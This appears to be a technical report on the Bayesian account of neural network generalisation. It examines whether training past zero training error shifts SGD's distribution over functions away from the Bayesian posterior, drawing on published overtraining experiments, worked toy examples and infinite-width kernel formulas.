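# Training length and the Bayesian account of neural network generalisation

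## What the Bayesian account predicts, and where training time enters

The Bayesian account of neural network generalisation seeks to explain why trained networks give correct answers on examples outside their training data. It predicts that training finds each solution about as often as it would turn up if someone repeatedly drew the network's internal settings at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. This prediction does not include training time, but every real training run stops at some point, and many continue long after the network has fitted its data. This raises the questions of whether the extra training shifts networks towards solutions that random drawing would rarely produce, and whether such a shift would refute the account or mean only that its numbers need correcting.

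### The generalisation puzzle

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the label "cat", using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and a training set of labelled examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples and calculates how changing each weight would change the loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or only narrowly correct outputs. It then moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

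The training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the true risk as the probability that a classifier mislabels a new example drawn at random from the same source as the training examples. Researchers can't compute the true risk without knowing that source, so they estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples held back from training. A network generalises well when its training error and test error are both low.

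Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and true risk only if the learner chooses from a class of functions too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Large networks do not meet that condition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, and with the usual aids to generalisation switched off, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy but scored 85.75% on the test set. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

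This architecture can express functions that generalise and functions that do not. Both kinds can achieve a perfect training score, so something else must favour the ones that generalise. In an August 2026 review of the debate, Sterkenburg and colleagues found that most proposed explanations posit a built-in preference among the functions that fit the data perfectly. The explanations differ on where this preference comes from.

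### From weights to functions

The Bayesian account holds that the preference for solutions that generalise is already present in the untrained network. Another possible source is SGD, whose steps might steer towards such solutions. The Bayesian account starts from the parameter-function map, a term used in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The map M assigns to each complete setting of the weights θ the function f that the network computes. A great many weight settings yield the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

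Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, built the account's central probabilities on this map. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights expresses f:

P(f) = ∫ 1{M(θ) = f} p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, usually a Gaussian, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that expresses f, weighted by p(θ), and is called the function's parameter volume.

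Bayes' rule then brings in the training set S:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise, so P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. Conditioning on the data rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. If f and g both fit and f has a thousand times the prior of g, it also has a thousand times the posterior. A procedure called Guess and Check produces functions with exactly these posterior probabilities by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data, but it would take hopelessly long on a training set of realistic size.

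Real networks get their weights from an optimiser. The corresponding quantity is the optimiser distribution, the probability that a training run which starts at random and stops at time t expresses f:

P_t(f|S) = ∬ 1{M(θ_t) = f} p_t(θ_t | θ_0, S) p(θ_0) dθ_0 dθ_t

The factor p_t(θ_t | θ_0, S) is the probability that a run starting from weights θ_0 ends with weights θ_t. The starting weights and the batches are both chosen at random. The Bayesian account is that P_t(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S).

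Testing this claim requires probabilities of individual functions, so researchers need a way to count functions. Mingard and colleagues identify a function with the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs, typically 100 images sorted into two classes. This still leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions that fit the training set. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each list appeared. With a much larger test set, almost every run would produce a new list and the counts would be uninformative; doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. But the small test set limits what the method can detect about training length. Two networks that agree on those 100 images count as the same function however much they differ on other inputs, so the method misses any change that leaves those 100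 labels the same.

### The bias towards simple functions

The account explains generalisation only if the prior is very uneven. Under a flat prior, all 10^30 lists would be equally likely. A typical list contains about 50 mistakes in 100, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The prior has to give these more accurate lists enough extra probability to make up for their rarity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it does, because it favours simple functions. They start from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which for networks reads

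P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces f. No algorithm can compute that length exactly, so in practice researchers use a compression measure instead. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f, so each added unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by the same factor.

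The main illustration is a network small enough to sample directly. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. In up to 10^10 random draws of the weights, the observed frequencies of these functions spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and all the frequent functions had low complexity. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, P(r) = 1/(r ln N), where r is a function's rank from most to least common and N = 2^128. If that law holds over the whole ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, since the range observable in 10^10 draws is about ten orders at most.

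The inequality alone does not establish a bias, because it only sets an upper bound, which a flat prior would also satisfy. The evidence for an uneven prior comes from the sampling. Not every network has such a prior. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Yang and Salman in which the bias fades in deep networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, once the variance of the random weights passes a threshold.

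A preference for simple functions also helps only when the target function is simple. The seven-input network generalised badly on complex targets. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, and they note that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, appeals to simplicity rest on an unstated, substantive assumption about the data. Mingard and colleagues, who favour the Bayesian account, partly agree. They write that simplicity bias does not guarantee generalisation without some hypothesis about the data.

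What the account does have is a theorem about the prior probability of the training set. For a learner that samples from P_B with m training examples, Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where ε is the expected error on new examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. If random networks express the training labels with a relatively high probability P(S), the expected error must be low, whatever one thinks of simplicity. For a fully connected network and 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the bound came to 16.9% and the measured error to 3.1%. For CIFAR10 photographs in two classes it came to 51.8%, against a measured 34.1%. A ceiling above 50% is no guarantee at all on a two-way choice, though the bound did rank the data sets in roughly the right order of difficulty.

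These measured errors come from networks trained by SGD, but the theorem covers sampling from P_B. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues make what they call an informal assumption that SGD samples close to uniformly from the zero-error region, the set of all weight settings that classify every training example correctly.

### What "first order determinant" means

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption at the level of functions. They concluded that P_B is the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds, with second-order differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings. "First order" here refers to a logarithmic scale. Among functions that fit the training data, P_B ranges over hundreds of orders of magnitude. For the functions that turn up most often in their main experiment, P_B is typically within a factor of ten of the probability that SGD finds the function. A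 factor of ten is tiny next to the full range, but it may matter to someone who uses the network, because it also separates a function that appears in 5% of runs from one that appears in half of them.

Mingard and colleagues offer P_B as an explanation of why overparameterised networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from how tuning gains the last few percentage points. The position is still current, since Sterkenburg and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Mingard and co-workers that again explains generalisation by a bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

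One early reason for caution was that P_B depends on the variance of the random weights, which the researcher has to choose. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of weights after SGD training was about ten times smaller than the value in their main calculations, and that a prior with the measured variance gave error bounds above 50%. They suggested that SGD may add its own bias, perhaps by finding flat parts of the zero-error region more often than their volume would predict.

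### Where training time enters

P_B(f|S) does not depend on training time t, but P_t(f|S) is defined only once t is chosen. Mingard and colleagues use first-fit stopping, which ends each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and they discard runs that don't reach that point within a set limit. A footnote to their definition also allows for overtraining, in which a run continues for a chosen number of further epochs with no training errors. Valle Pérez and colleagues also stopped at 100% training accuracy when they compared measured errors with their bound. Most of the original evidence for the Bayesian account therefore describes networks when they first fit the data.

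The arguments for expecting agreement with P_B also concern how SGD arrives at a function. Mingard and colleagues describe a landscape of basins, in which the size of f's basin is its parameter volume. The chance that SGD finds f depends on its basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting weights from which the optimiser ends up at f. The two sizes need not be equal, but if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins of attraction should follow them at least roughly. Agreement should therefore weaken when volumes differ less, and it did when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, which flattens the posterior. The functions found by both methods then accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. This result supports the argument but does not prove it. The size of a basin of attraction also depends on when the run ends,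 since the same starting weights may lead to one function at the first fit and to another a thousand epochs later.

Their other argument comes from evolutionary biology. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied populations in which random mutations change genotypes, while selection acts on the resulting phenotypes, such as the folded shape of an RNA molecule. As with weights and functions, many genotypes give the same phenotype, in very unequal numbers. For a diverse population of N individuals with genome length L and mutation rate μ, all of phenotype q, they derived the median time until a new phenotype p first appears:

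T_p = ln 2 / (N L μ φ_pq)

φ_pq is the average probability that a single mutation turns phenotype q into p. It is roughly the share of all genotypes that produce p, so a phenotype a million times rarer takes about a million times longer to appear. In one RNA simulation, 4,933 of the phenotypes one mutation away appeared within two billion generations, and 3,705 did not. Frequent phenotypes can take over a population while much fitter ones have not yet appeared.

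Mingard and colleagues see the same logic in SGD, which would tend to reach high-volume functions first. They call the analogy intriguing and in need of more work. Its weak point is that SGD follows a gradient, whereas mutations are undirected. The analogy also bears on training length, because in the evolutionary formula frequent phenotypes have an advantage only while the search is short. Given enough time, the rare phenotype appears, and if it is fitter, selection can then favour it. Similarly, an optimiser that continues after first fitting the data may leave the function it reached first if the loss is still lower for some fitting functions than for others.

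Neither argument requires a steady state, in which the probabilities have stopped changing, but another argument does. Gradient descent with a small amount of uniform random noise eventually settles into a distribution that can be read as a Bayesian posterior. If SGD behaved like that, more training would bring P_t closer to P_B. Mingard and colleagues doubt this argument because SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and because the required assumptions may hold only on prohibitively long time-scales. They consider the arrival argument more relevant to their networks because they stop training at the first fit.

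### Cells in the zero-error region

The zero-error region can be divided into cells, one for each function. A function's cell contains all the weight settings in the region that produce its labels on the test inputs, and may consist of several separate pieces. P_B(f|S) is the volume of f's cell as a share of the whole region. First-fit stopping records the cell where each run enters the region.

After a network enters the zero-error region, its weights usually keep moving, because it can label every training example correctly and still have a loss above zero. Movement inside a cell changes the weights but not the function. Longer training changes the distribution over functions only if runs cross from one cell into another and the crossings do not balance out. Valle Pérez and colleagues, citing earlier studies of the loss surface, remark that the zero-error region seems to be mostly flat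 and connected. If so, neighbouring cells need not have a high loss barrier between them. Whether runs cross depends on what pushes the weights after the first fit, and in which direction.

A classifier with two weights shows how much this can matter. Only the direction of its weight vector matters, and the initial direction is uniform on a circle. The classifier labels an input positive when the input lies within 90 degrees of the weight vector. The two training examples, at 0 and 90 degrees, are both positive. Only weight directions between 0 and 90 degrees label both correctly, so the zero-error region is a 90-degree arc and P(S) = 1/4. The single test input is at −30 degrees. Within the arc, weight directions from 0 to 60 degrees label it positive (function f1), and those from 60 to 90 degrees label it negative (function f2). The prior of f1 is 60/360 = 1/6, and dividing by P(S) gives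 P_B(f1|S) = 2/3.

Now stipulate a training rule. A run that starts outside the arc rotates towards it by the shortest way and stops on entering, and a run that starts inside stays put. A quarter of all runs start inside, and two thirds of those express f1. The other three quarters split evenly between the two ends of the arc, because what matters for them is which end is nearer and not how wide the cell behind it is. Under first-fit stopping,

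P(f1) = 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 13/24 ≈ 0.54

which is somewhat below the Bayesian 0.67. Suppose next that long training drives every run on to the centre of the arc, at 45 degrees, the direction with the largest margin, meaning the one that keeps the training examples as far as possible from being misclassified. The centre lies in f1's cell, so P(f1) becomes 1. Every run that had stopped in f2's cell, 11 in 24 of the total, has crossed the line at 60 degrees.

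The rotation rule is made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and nothing here shows that SGD follows it in a real network. In the example, longer training favoured the function with the higher P_B only because there was a single test input, and one cut always leaves the centre of the arc in the larger piece. With two test inputs instead, at −40 and −50 degrees, the arc is divided into cells of 40, 10 and 40 degrees. The middle function has a Bayesian probability of 1/9, the lowest of the three. First-fit stopping gives it 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36, since only runs that start in its cell end there. With long training, every run ends on the middle function, so its probability is 1.

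## Experiments that continued training past zero error

In the example with two test inputs, long training moved every run onto the function that the Bayesian account rated least likely. One reader of the original experiments raised a similar possibility for real networks, suggesting that SGD might look less and less like random search the longer it runs. The reader was responding to a 2020 post on an online forum, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, in which Joar Skalse presented the experiments he had worked on with Mingard.

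### A prediction about overtraining

Another commenter in the discussion made this suggestion testable, in a comment labelled "Falsifiable Hypothesis". The commenter hypothesised that overtraining would make functions that random sampling rarely produces more likely, and functions that it often produces less likely. In this report's notation, P_t(f|S) should rise with t where P_B(f|S) is small and fall where it is large. One of the researchers replied that they had already overtrained networks and that this did not seem to make much difference to the probabilities, citing page 47 of their paper.

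The discussion also produced a geometrical reason to expect little change. First-fit stopping leaves the weights just inside the edge of the zero-error region, whereas Guess and Check draws from the whole region. In a space with many dimensions, though, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share of the volume within a distance ε of the surface is

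1 − (1 − ε)^d

The main network has about 1.85 million weights. In a ball with that many dimensions, an outer shell with a thickness of 1/100,000 of the radius contains all but about 1/100,000,000 of the volume. A random draw from the zero-error region would therefore also land near the edge, and the researcher thought this was why overtraining changed so little.

The argument is incomplete because the zero-error region is not a ball, and the formula describes only how deep inside the region a typical point lies. A random draw and a network that has just reached zero error can both lie near the edge but on different parts of it. For the two distributions to agree, SGD must also enter each function's cell roughly in proportion to the cell's volume, which the depth of a typical point does not ensure. Overtraining could also move a network from one cell to the next without taking it any deeper.

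The account also depends on what counts as fitting the data. A reader who later reviewed the post summarised it as a Bayesian update on the weights being optimal. If "optimal" means that the network makes no training errors, a run meets the condition when it first fits the data. If it means that the loss is as low as possible, the run may never meet it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on each example in a two-class task is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the strength of the network's output in favour of the correct label. This stays above zero however large z becomes, so a lower loss is always possible. P_B uses the first condition, so it does not specify how the network changes as the loss continues to fall.

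### The comparison at first fit

The effect of overtraining has to be judged against how well the two distributions agree when training error first reaches zero. The main experiment used 10,000 training images and 100 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, sorted into odd and even. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

The researchers estimated P_B with a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) instead of Guess and Check. An NNGP is the distribution over functions produced by an infinitely wide network with random weights. The network's outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so a standard formula can condition them on training data. The researchers used +1 and −1 as numerical targets for the two labels and assumed a little Gaussian noise. Each draw of outputs for the 100 test images gives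 one function, defined by the signs of those outputs. The matching SGD runs used squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between each output and its target.

Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million functions from the NNGP. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the NNGP's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample.

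This is close agreement, given that 10^30 functions were possible. However, about 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended on functions that never appeared in a million draws from the NNGP. If the forum hypothesis is right, the share of such runs should grow with overtraining.

### Sixty-four further epochs

Mingard and colleagues ran their overtraining experiments with four variants of SGD: Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. Each variant adjusts the step size for every weight according to past gradients. None of the runs they label as overtrained used plain SGD, the optimiser named in the forum hypothesis. Each overtrained run continued until it had completed 64 epochs without a training error, which is about 5,000 further steps with batches of 128 images.

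The clearest comparison is for networks trained with cross-entropy loss, where the paper gives the mean test error for all four optimisers with and without overtraining.

| Optimiser | Error at first fit | Error after 64 epochs of overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

One caption in the paper's main text gives 2.63% for Adagrad with overtraining. The appendix twice gives that figure for the run without overtraining, so the caption is probably a mistake.

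Overtraining lowered the error in all four cases, though only negligibly for RMSprop. Mingard and colleagues also compared plots of each function's optimiser probability against its P_B. With overtraining, the function with the fewest errors became slightly more probable, and the points scattered less about the trend over the whole range of probabilities. They concluded that, for cross-entropy loss, overtraining on average brings the optimiser distribution closer to the Bayesian one. They suggest this may be because a longer run lets the optimiser sample functions with probabilities closer to their steady-state average.

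If that reading is right, the forum hypothesis had the direction wrong, at least for this network over 64 epochs. However, the reading is based on visual inspection of the plots, since the researchers give no numerical measure of the distance between the two distributions. A smaller sample also produces more scatter, because each function turns up fewer times, and a count of only ten is uncertain by about a third. For each optimiser, the captions state the number of runs for only one of the two plots.

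The figure on page 47, which the forum reply cited, shows Adam with overtraining and the other three optimisers without it, so it doesn't compare the same optimiser before and after overtraining. According to its caption, overtraining has a milder effect than changing the optimiser. The errors support this, since overtraining lowered Adam's error by 0.47 percentage points, while switching from Adam to RMSprop at the first fit lowered it by 1.18.

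A milder effect can still involve many runs. On 100 test images, overtraining reduced the average number of mistakes made by networks trained with Adam from 2.20 to 1.73. If it corrected one or two mistakes in each network it changed, then about a quarter to a half of the networks must have ended on a different function. The share would be higher if some networks got worse. The reply that overtraining made little difference is fair for probabilities on a logarithmic scale, but the answer to at least one test image may have changed in a large minority of the Adam runs.

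The evidence for squared loss is harder to interpret. Adagrad with 64 epochs of overtraining had a mean error of 1.53% over 100,000 runs, close to the NNGP's 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues report very similar agreement without overtraining, but they don't give a matching error. In the published version of the paper, they also report an error of 1.14% for Adagrad with squared loss and batches of 128, and don't mention overtraining. The higher error with overtraining could be due entirely to a difference in batch size. They don't state the batch size for the 1.53% result, but their default was 32, and in their squared-loss experiments with Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 lowered the error from 1.88% to 1.22%.

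### Where the agreement was weaker

On odd and even digits, a few tens of functions hold most of the posterior, so a network is likely to reach only a few functions through overtraining. The posterior was even more concentrated for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, trained on pictures of clothing. SGD and the NNGP each produced the same single function more than 99% of the time. The effect of training length should be easier to see where the posterior is flatter, and several of the experiments that stopped on first reaching zero error had flatter posteriors or weaker agreement between SGD and the NNGP.

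SGD and the NNGP disagreed most when some training labels were incorrect. Using 50 test images and correct training labels, Mingard and colleagues measured mean errors of 2.64% for SGD and 3.22% for the NNGP. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, the error rose to 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the NNGP. With the randomised labels, about three quarters of the SGD runs ended on functions that did not appear in the NNGP sample.

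Part of a shortfall like this can come from sampling. If a distribution is spread over more functions than there are draws, two samples from it will have few functions in common. But sampling cannot explain the difference in error, because two samples from one distribution would have nearly the same mean error, and here one mean is more than twice the other. With noisy labels, SGD stopped at the first fit produces worse functions than the NNGP posterior. The researchers do not report overtraining these networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether further training would close the gap or widen it.

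With little training data, the optimiser departed from the posterior in the other direction. These are the errors that Mingard and colleagues report for Adagrad with squared loss:

| Training images | Adagrad | NNGP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.68% | 5.29% |
| 5,000 | 1.24% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 1.14% | 1.61% |

At 1,000 images, Adagrad's error was about half the NNGP's, and the functions in the NNGP sample covered only about 40% of Adagrad's probability. The prior alone does not account for Adagrad's lower error. Either the optimiser adds a useful bias, or the NNGP poorly approximates the finite network's posterior. With more data, the gap in error narrowed and the correlation tightened. The correlation also tightened for Adam with cross-entropy loss as its error fell from 6.65% at 1,000 images to 0.89% at 20,000.

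Overlap was also incomplete on two other data sets. On a small set of radar measurements, with 301 training examples, the shared functions held 99.8% of Adam's probability but only 43.1% of the NNGP's. Adam concentrated on a narrower group of functions and had a lower error, 4.59% against 5.41%. For a recurrent network that classified film reviews, the shared functions held 77.0% of the optimiser's probability and 54.1% of the NNGP's. That comparison used only 2,200 trained networks, and the errors were similar, at 5.22% and 5.04%, so the small samples may explain much of the missing overlap.

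Mingard and colleagues ran one experiment without the Gaussian process. They returned to the small network with seven binary inputs, trained it on 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and estimated P_B by Guess and Check with ten billion draws, which is feasible on so small a problem. SGD with cross-entropy loss consistently favoured the most likely functions about twice as strongly as the posterior did. In this network, the optimiser distribution was therefore already tilted towards likely functions at the first fit, whereas the forum hypothesis predicts the opposite tilt for overtraining. They chose fairly simple target functions because random draws produced them often enough to count.

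Batch size affects training length more directly, because it sets the number of steps in an epoch. With 10,000 images, an epoch takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32, 79 steps at 128 and 20 steps at 512. Networks trained using Adam with cross-entropy loss, and stopped when they first fit the training data, had mean errors of 1.13%, 2.20% and 2.67% at those batch sizes. Quadrupling the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, reduced the error at 512 to 2.14%. The researchers cite earlier studies suggesting that small batches help because they allow more steps per epoch, and that overtraining or a higher learning rate can produce a similar gain.

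Their figures support this only in part. If only the number of steps mattered, about 5,000 extra steps at a batch size of 128 should have been more than enough to match the result at 32. Overtraining reduced the error to 1.73%, which left a little over half of the gap. Where a run first enters the zero-error region, or the amount of noise in its steps, seems to have had an effect that 64 more epochs did not remove. The pattern also depends on the loss function, since larger batches gave lower error with squared loss.

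### What the experiments could detect

The plots of individual functions show some kinds of change better than others. Suppose overtraining moved a fifth of all runs away from the common functions and spread them over many rare ones. Each common function would fall from a probability p to 0.8p, a shift of about a tenth of a decade on a logarithmic axis, which is hard to see in a cloud of points covering several decades. The rare functions would not stand out either, because Mingard and colleagues usually place any function found fewer than ten times on the edge of the plot, as its frequency is too uncertain.

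The forum hypothesis could therefore be false for almost every function in the plot and still be true of the unlikely functions taken together. To test this, one can add up the optimiser's probability over all functions whose P_B lies below some threshold, at the first fit and again after overtraining. The researchers give such a total for SGD at the first fit, where 2.3% of its probability lies outside the shared functions, but not for the overtrained runs.

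The mean error is a partial check because it includes the rare functions. Overtrained Adam averaged 1.73 mistakes in 100, so at most about 17% of its runs can have made ten or more. This rules out a large shift towards functions that generalise badly, but not one towards rare functions that generalise well. There are 4,950 functions with exactly two mistakes on 100 images, and most of them are rare because they get an easy image wrong. A run that moved from a common two-mistake function to a rare one would not change the mean error.

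The choice of test images also limits what can be concluded from the results. The probability of misclassification varied by many orders of magnitude between images, and a few hard images accounted for most of the error. Adam's improvement of 0.47 mistakes could therefore come from one or two images near the decision boundary. On a different set of 100 test images, Adam's error at the first fit was 1.62% instead of 2.20%, a larger difference than overtraining made.

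The small size of the test set also matters. If overtraining changed a network's label on one input in a thousand, a random set of 100 images would contain none of the affected inputs about 90% of the time. Small differences in probability can also compound over a larger set. The researchers found that networks misclassify different images roughly independently, which lets them estimate the probability of a long list of labels by multiplying the probabilities of shorter lists. A 10% difference on each set of 100 images, if it always went in the same direction, would therefore become a factor of almost 14,000 over 10,000 images. The plots show close agreement for lists of 100 labels, but this may not hold for longer lists.

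With cross-entropy loss, the researchers could not sample the posterior exactly, so they estimated P_B using expectation propagation, which replaces a complicated posterior with a Gaussian one. In the small seven-input network, where they could check the estimates against direct sampling, the probabilities tended to be too low, especially for complex target functions. They corrected the overall level by multiplying every estimate by a constant, which was 3.59 for the MNIST network, 97 for the radar data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The correction does not change the relative odds of different functions, but it means that the cross-entropy plots cannot be used to test whether the overall level was right.

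This matters less for the before-and-after comparison, because a function's estimated P_B is the same in both plots. Any change between them comes from the optimiser or from sampling noise. It is less certain that the change brings the optimiser closer to the true posterior. If the estimates distort the slope of the relationship, points can gather more tightly around the trend without moving closer to the probabilities that Guess and Check would give.

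The two versions of the posterior also impose different conditions on how the network fits the training data. For cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues require only that the network classify every training example correctly. They justify this as the best match for an optimiser that stops when it first makes no training errors, and they explicitly distinguish the overtrained runs from this case. For squared loss, the noise variance of 0.002 corresponds to outputs typically within about 0.045 of their targets. A network that has just reached zero training error needs only the right sign on each output, so its outputs may be much further from the targets. Longer training with squared loss pulls the outputs towards +1 and −1. If agreement with the NNGP then improved, this could be partly because the network now met the posterior's condition.

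The researchers also compared optimisers without using the estimated posterior P_B, by plotting the function probabilities of one optimiser directly against those of another. At a batch size of 128, Adam closely resembled Adagrad, and RMSprop closely resembled Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 was also very similar to RMSprop with a batch size of 128. The researchers made these direct comparisons only between different optimisers or batch settings, not between the same setup with and without overtraining. Plotting a single optimiser at two stopping times would show which functions became more or less probable with further training, regardless of any errors in P_B.

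The experiments also used only two stopping times, so they provide little information about the rate of change. RMSprop's error hardly changed in 64 epochs. Its distribution over functions may have settled by then, or it may have been changing too slowly to detect in 64 epochs.

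## Infinitely wide networks at every training time

For an infinitely wide network with squared loss, a formula gives the distribution over functions at every training time. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived it in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each step uses the whole training set, so the only randomness comes from the starting weights.

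### The output at time t

In a very wide network, tiny changes in many weights add up to a large change in the output. Training can therefore fit the data while every weight stays close to its starting value. Over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so Lee and colleagues replace the network with the linear function with the same value and slopes at the starting weights.

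The slopes enter through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for two inputs x and x′ is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_i (∂f(x)/∂θ_i)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_i)

The sum runs over all the weights. The NTK measures how much a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. In a finite network, the NTK depends on the starting weights and changes during training, but at infinite width it is the same whatever the starting weights and stays fixed.

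Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets (+1 or −1), f_0 the output before training and η the learning rate. The output on a test input x at time t is

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + c_t(x) [Y − f_0(X)]

c_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt))

The square bracket lists the initial errors on the training examples. c_t(x) contains one coefficient per example, which determines how much that example's error changes the test output. The last factor in c_t(x) gives the part of the errors that training has corrected by time t. Θ⁻¹ accounts for overlap between training examples, so that near-duplicates don't count twice, and Θ(x, X) applies the corrections to the test input.

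Before training, the outputs follow the NNGP, with mean zero and a covariance K. Since f_t(x) only adds and rescales these Gaussian outputs, it is also Gaussian, with

mean m_t(x) = c_t(x) Y

variance v_t(x) = K(x, x) − 2 c_t(x) K(X, x) + c_t(x) K c_t(x)ᵀ

The mean starts at zero and moves away from it as the network fits the labels. In the variance, K(x, x) is the initial spread of the test output over random initialisations. The second term removes spread that the test output shares with the training outputs, because training replaces the initial values of those outputs. The third term adds some spread back, because the initial errors, and therefore the corrections, differ between runs. The same calculation gives the covariance between any two test inputs. P_t(f|S) is then the probability that the signs of a draw from the joint Gaussian match f's labels.

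Some errors shrink much faster than others. Suppose that two training examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other. The eigenvalues of the matrix Θ, which set how fast errors decay, are then 1.8 and 0.2. Errors with the same sign on both examples decay nine times as fast as errors with opposite signs, so similar inputs with different labels take longest to fit.

Lee and colleagues prove that the linear model stays accurate however long training lasts. If the learning rate is small enough, the largest gap between its output and the real network's at any time during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width. The theorem applies when the training set stays fixed as the width grows. To check this, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formulas throughout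 training.

### Training only the last layer

If training changes only the last layer's weights, Θ becomes equal to K. The formulas simplify to

m_t(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

v_t(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−2ηKt)) K(X, x)

As t grows, both exponentials go to zero, leaving exactly the NNGP posterior for a network whose outputs equal their training targets with no noise. Lee and colleagues credit this equivalence to Matthews and co-workers, who in 2017 used the name "sample-then-optimize" for the method of drawing a sample from the posterior by training random initial weights to convergence.

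A model with two weights shows why this works. Its output is a weighted sum of two features, and the weights, u₁ and u₂, start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The single training input has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the test input has features (0.8, 0.6), so both outputs have a prior variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The training output is just u₁, so gradient flow moves u₁ towards 1 and leaves u₂ where it started. Conditioning on the training label also fixes u₁ at 1 and leaves the distribution of u₂ unchanged. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general version, where a posterior draw of the weights is a prior draw plus a correction computed from the data.

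Let the fitted fraction a = 1 − e^(−ηt) be the share of the initial error that training has removed. The test output has mean 0.8a and variance 1 − 0.64(2a − a²). The probability of a positive test label is 0.50 before training (a = 0), 0.71 halfway (a = 0.5) and 0.91 at the end (a = 1). In this case, longer training brings the output distribution closer to the posterior, and once a reaches 0.99, further training raises the probability by at most about 0.002.

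Some spread remains at the end of training because u₂ stays random. This is specific to models with more weights than the data can determine. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, by Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, also treats gradient descent from random starts as a sampler, and describes its paths as moving towards modes, the peaks of the distribution. If there were a single peak, enough training would bring every run to the same point, and the sample would be far narrower than the posterior. But the wide network has a continuum of equally good solutions, and each run stops at the one nearest its start.

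However, 0.91 is based on a stricter condition than P_B. The noise-free posterior keeps only draws in which u₁ is exactly 1, while Guess and Check would here keep every draw with u₁ above zero. Among the draws with u₁ above zero, the test label is positive with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 0.80.

Stopping each run at its first fit gives a third probability of a positive test label, about 0.65. Half of all runs start with u₁ above zero and stop at once, and 80% of these give a positive test label. The other half stop when u₁ reaches zero, where the test label depends only on the sign of u₂ and is positive half the time. Training all runs for longer raises the probability to 0.91, passing the 0.80 given by Guess and Check. Whether overtraining brings the optimiser closer to "the posterior" therefore depends on whether the posterior requires correct labels or exact outputs. In this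 example, the more likely test label becomes more probable throughout training, contrary to the forum hypothesis.

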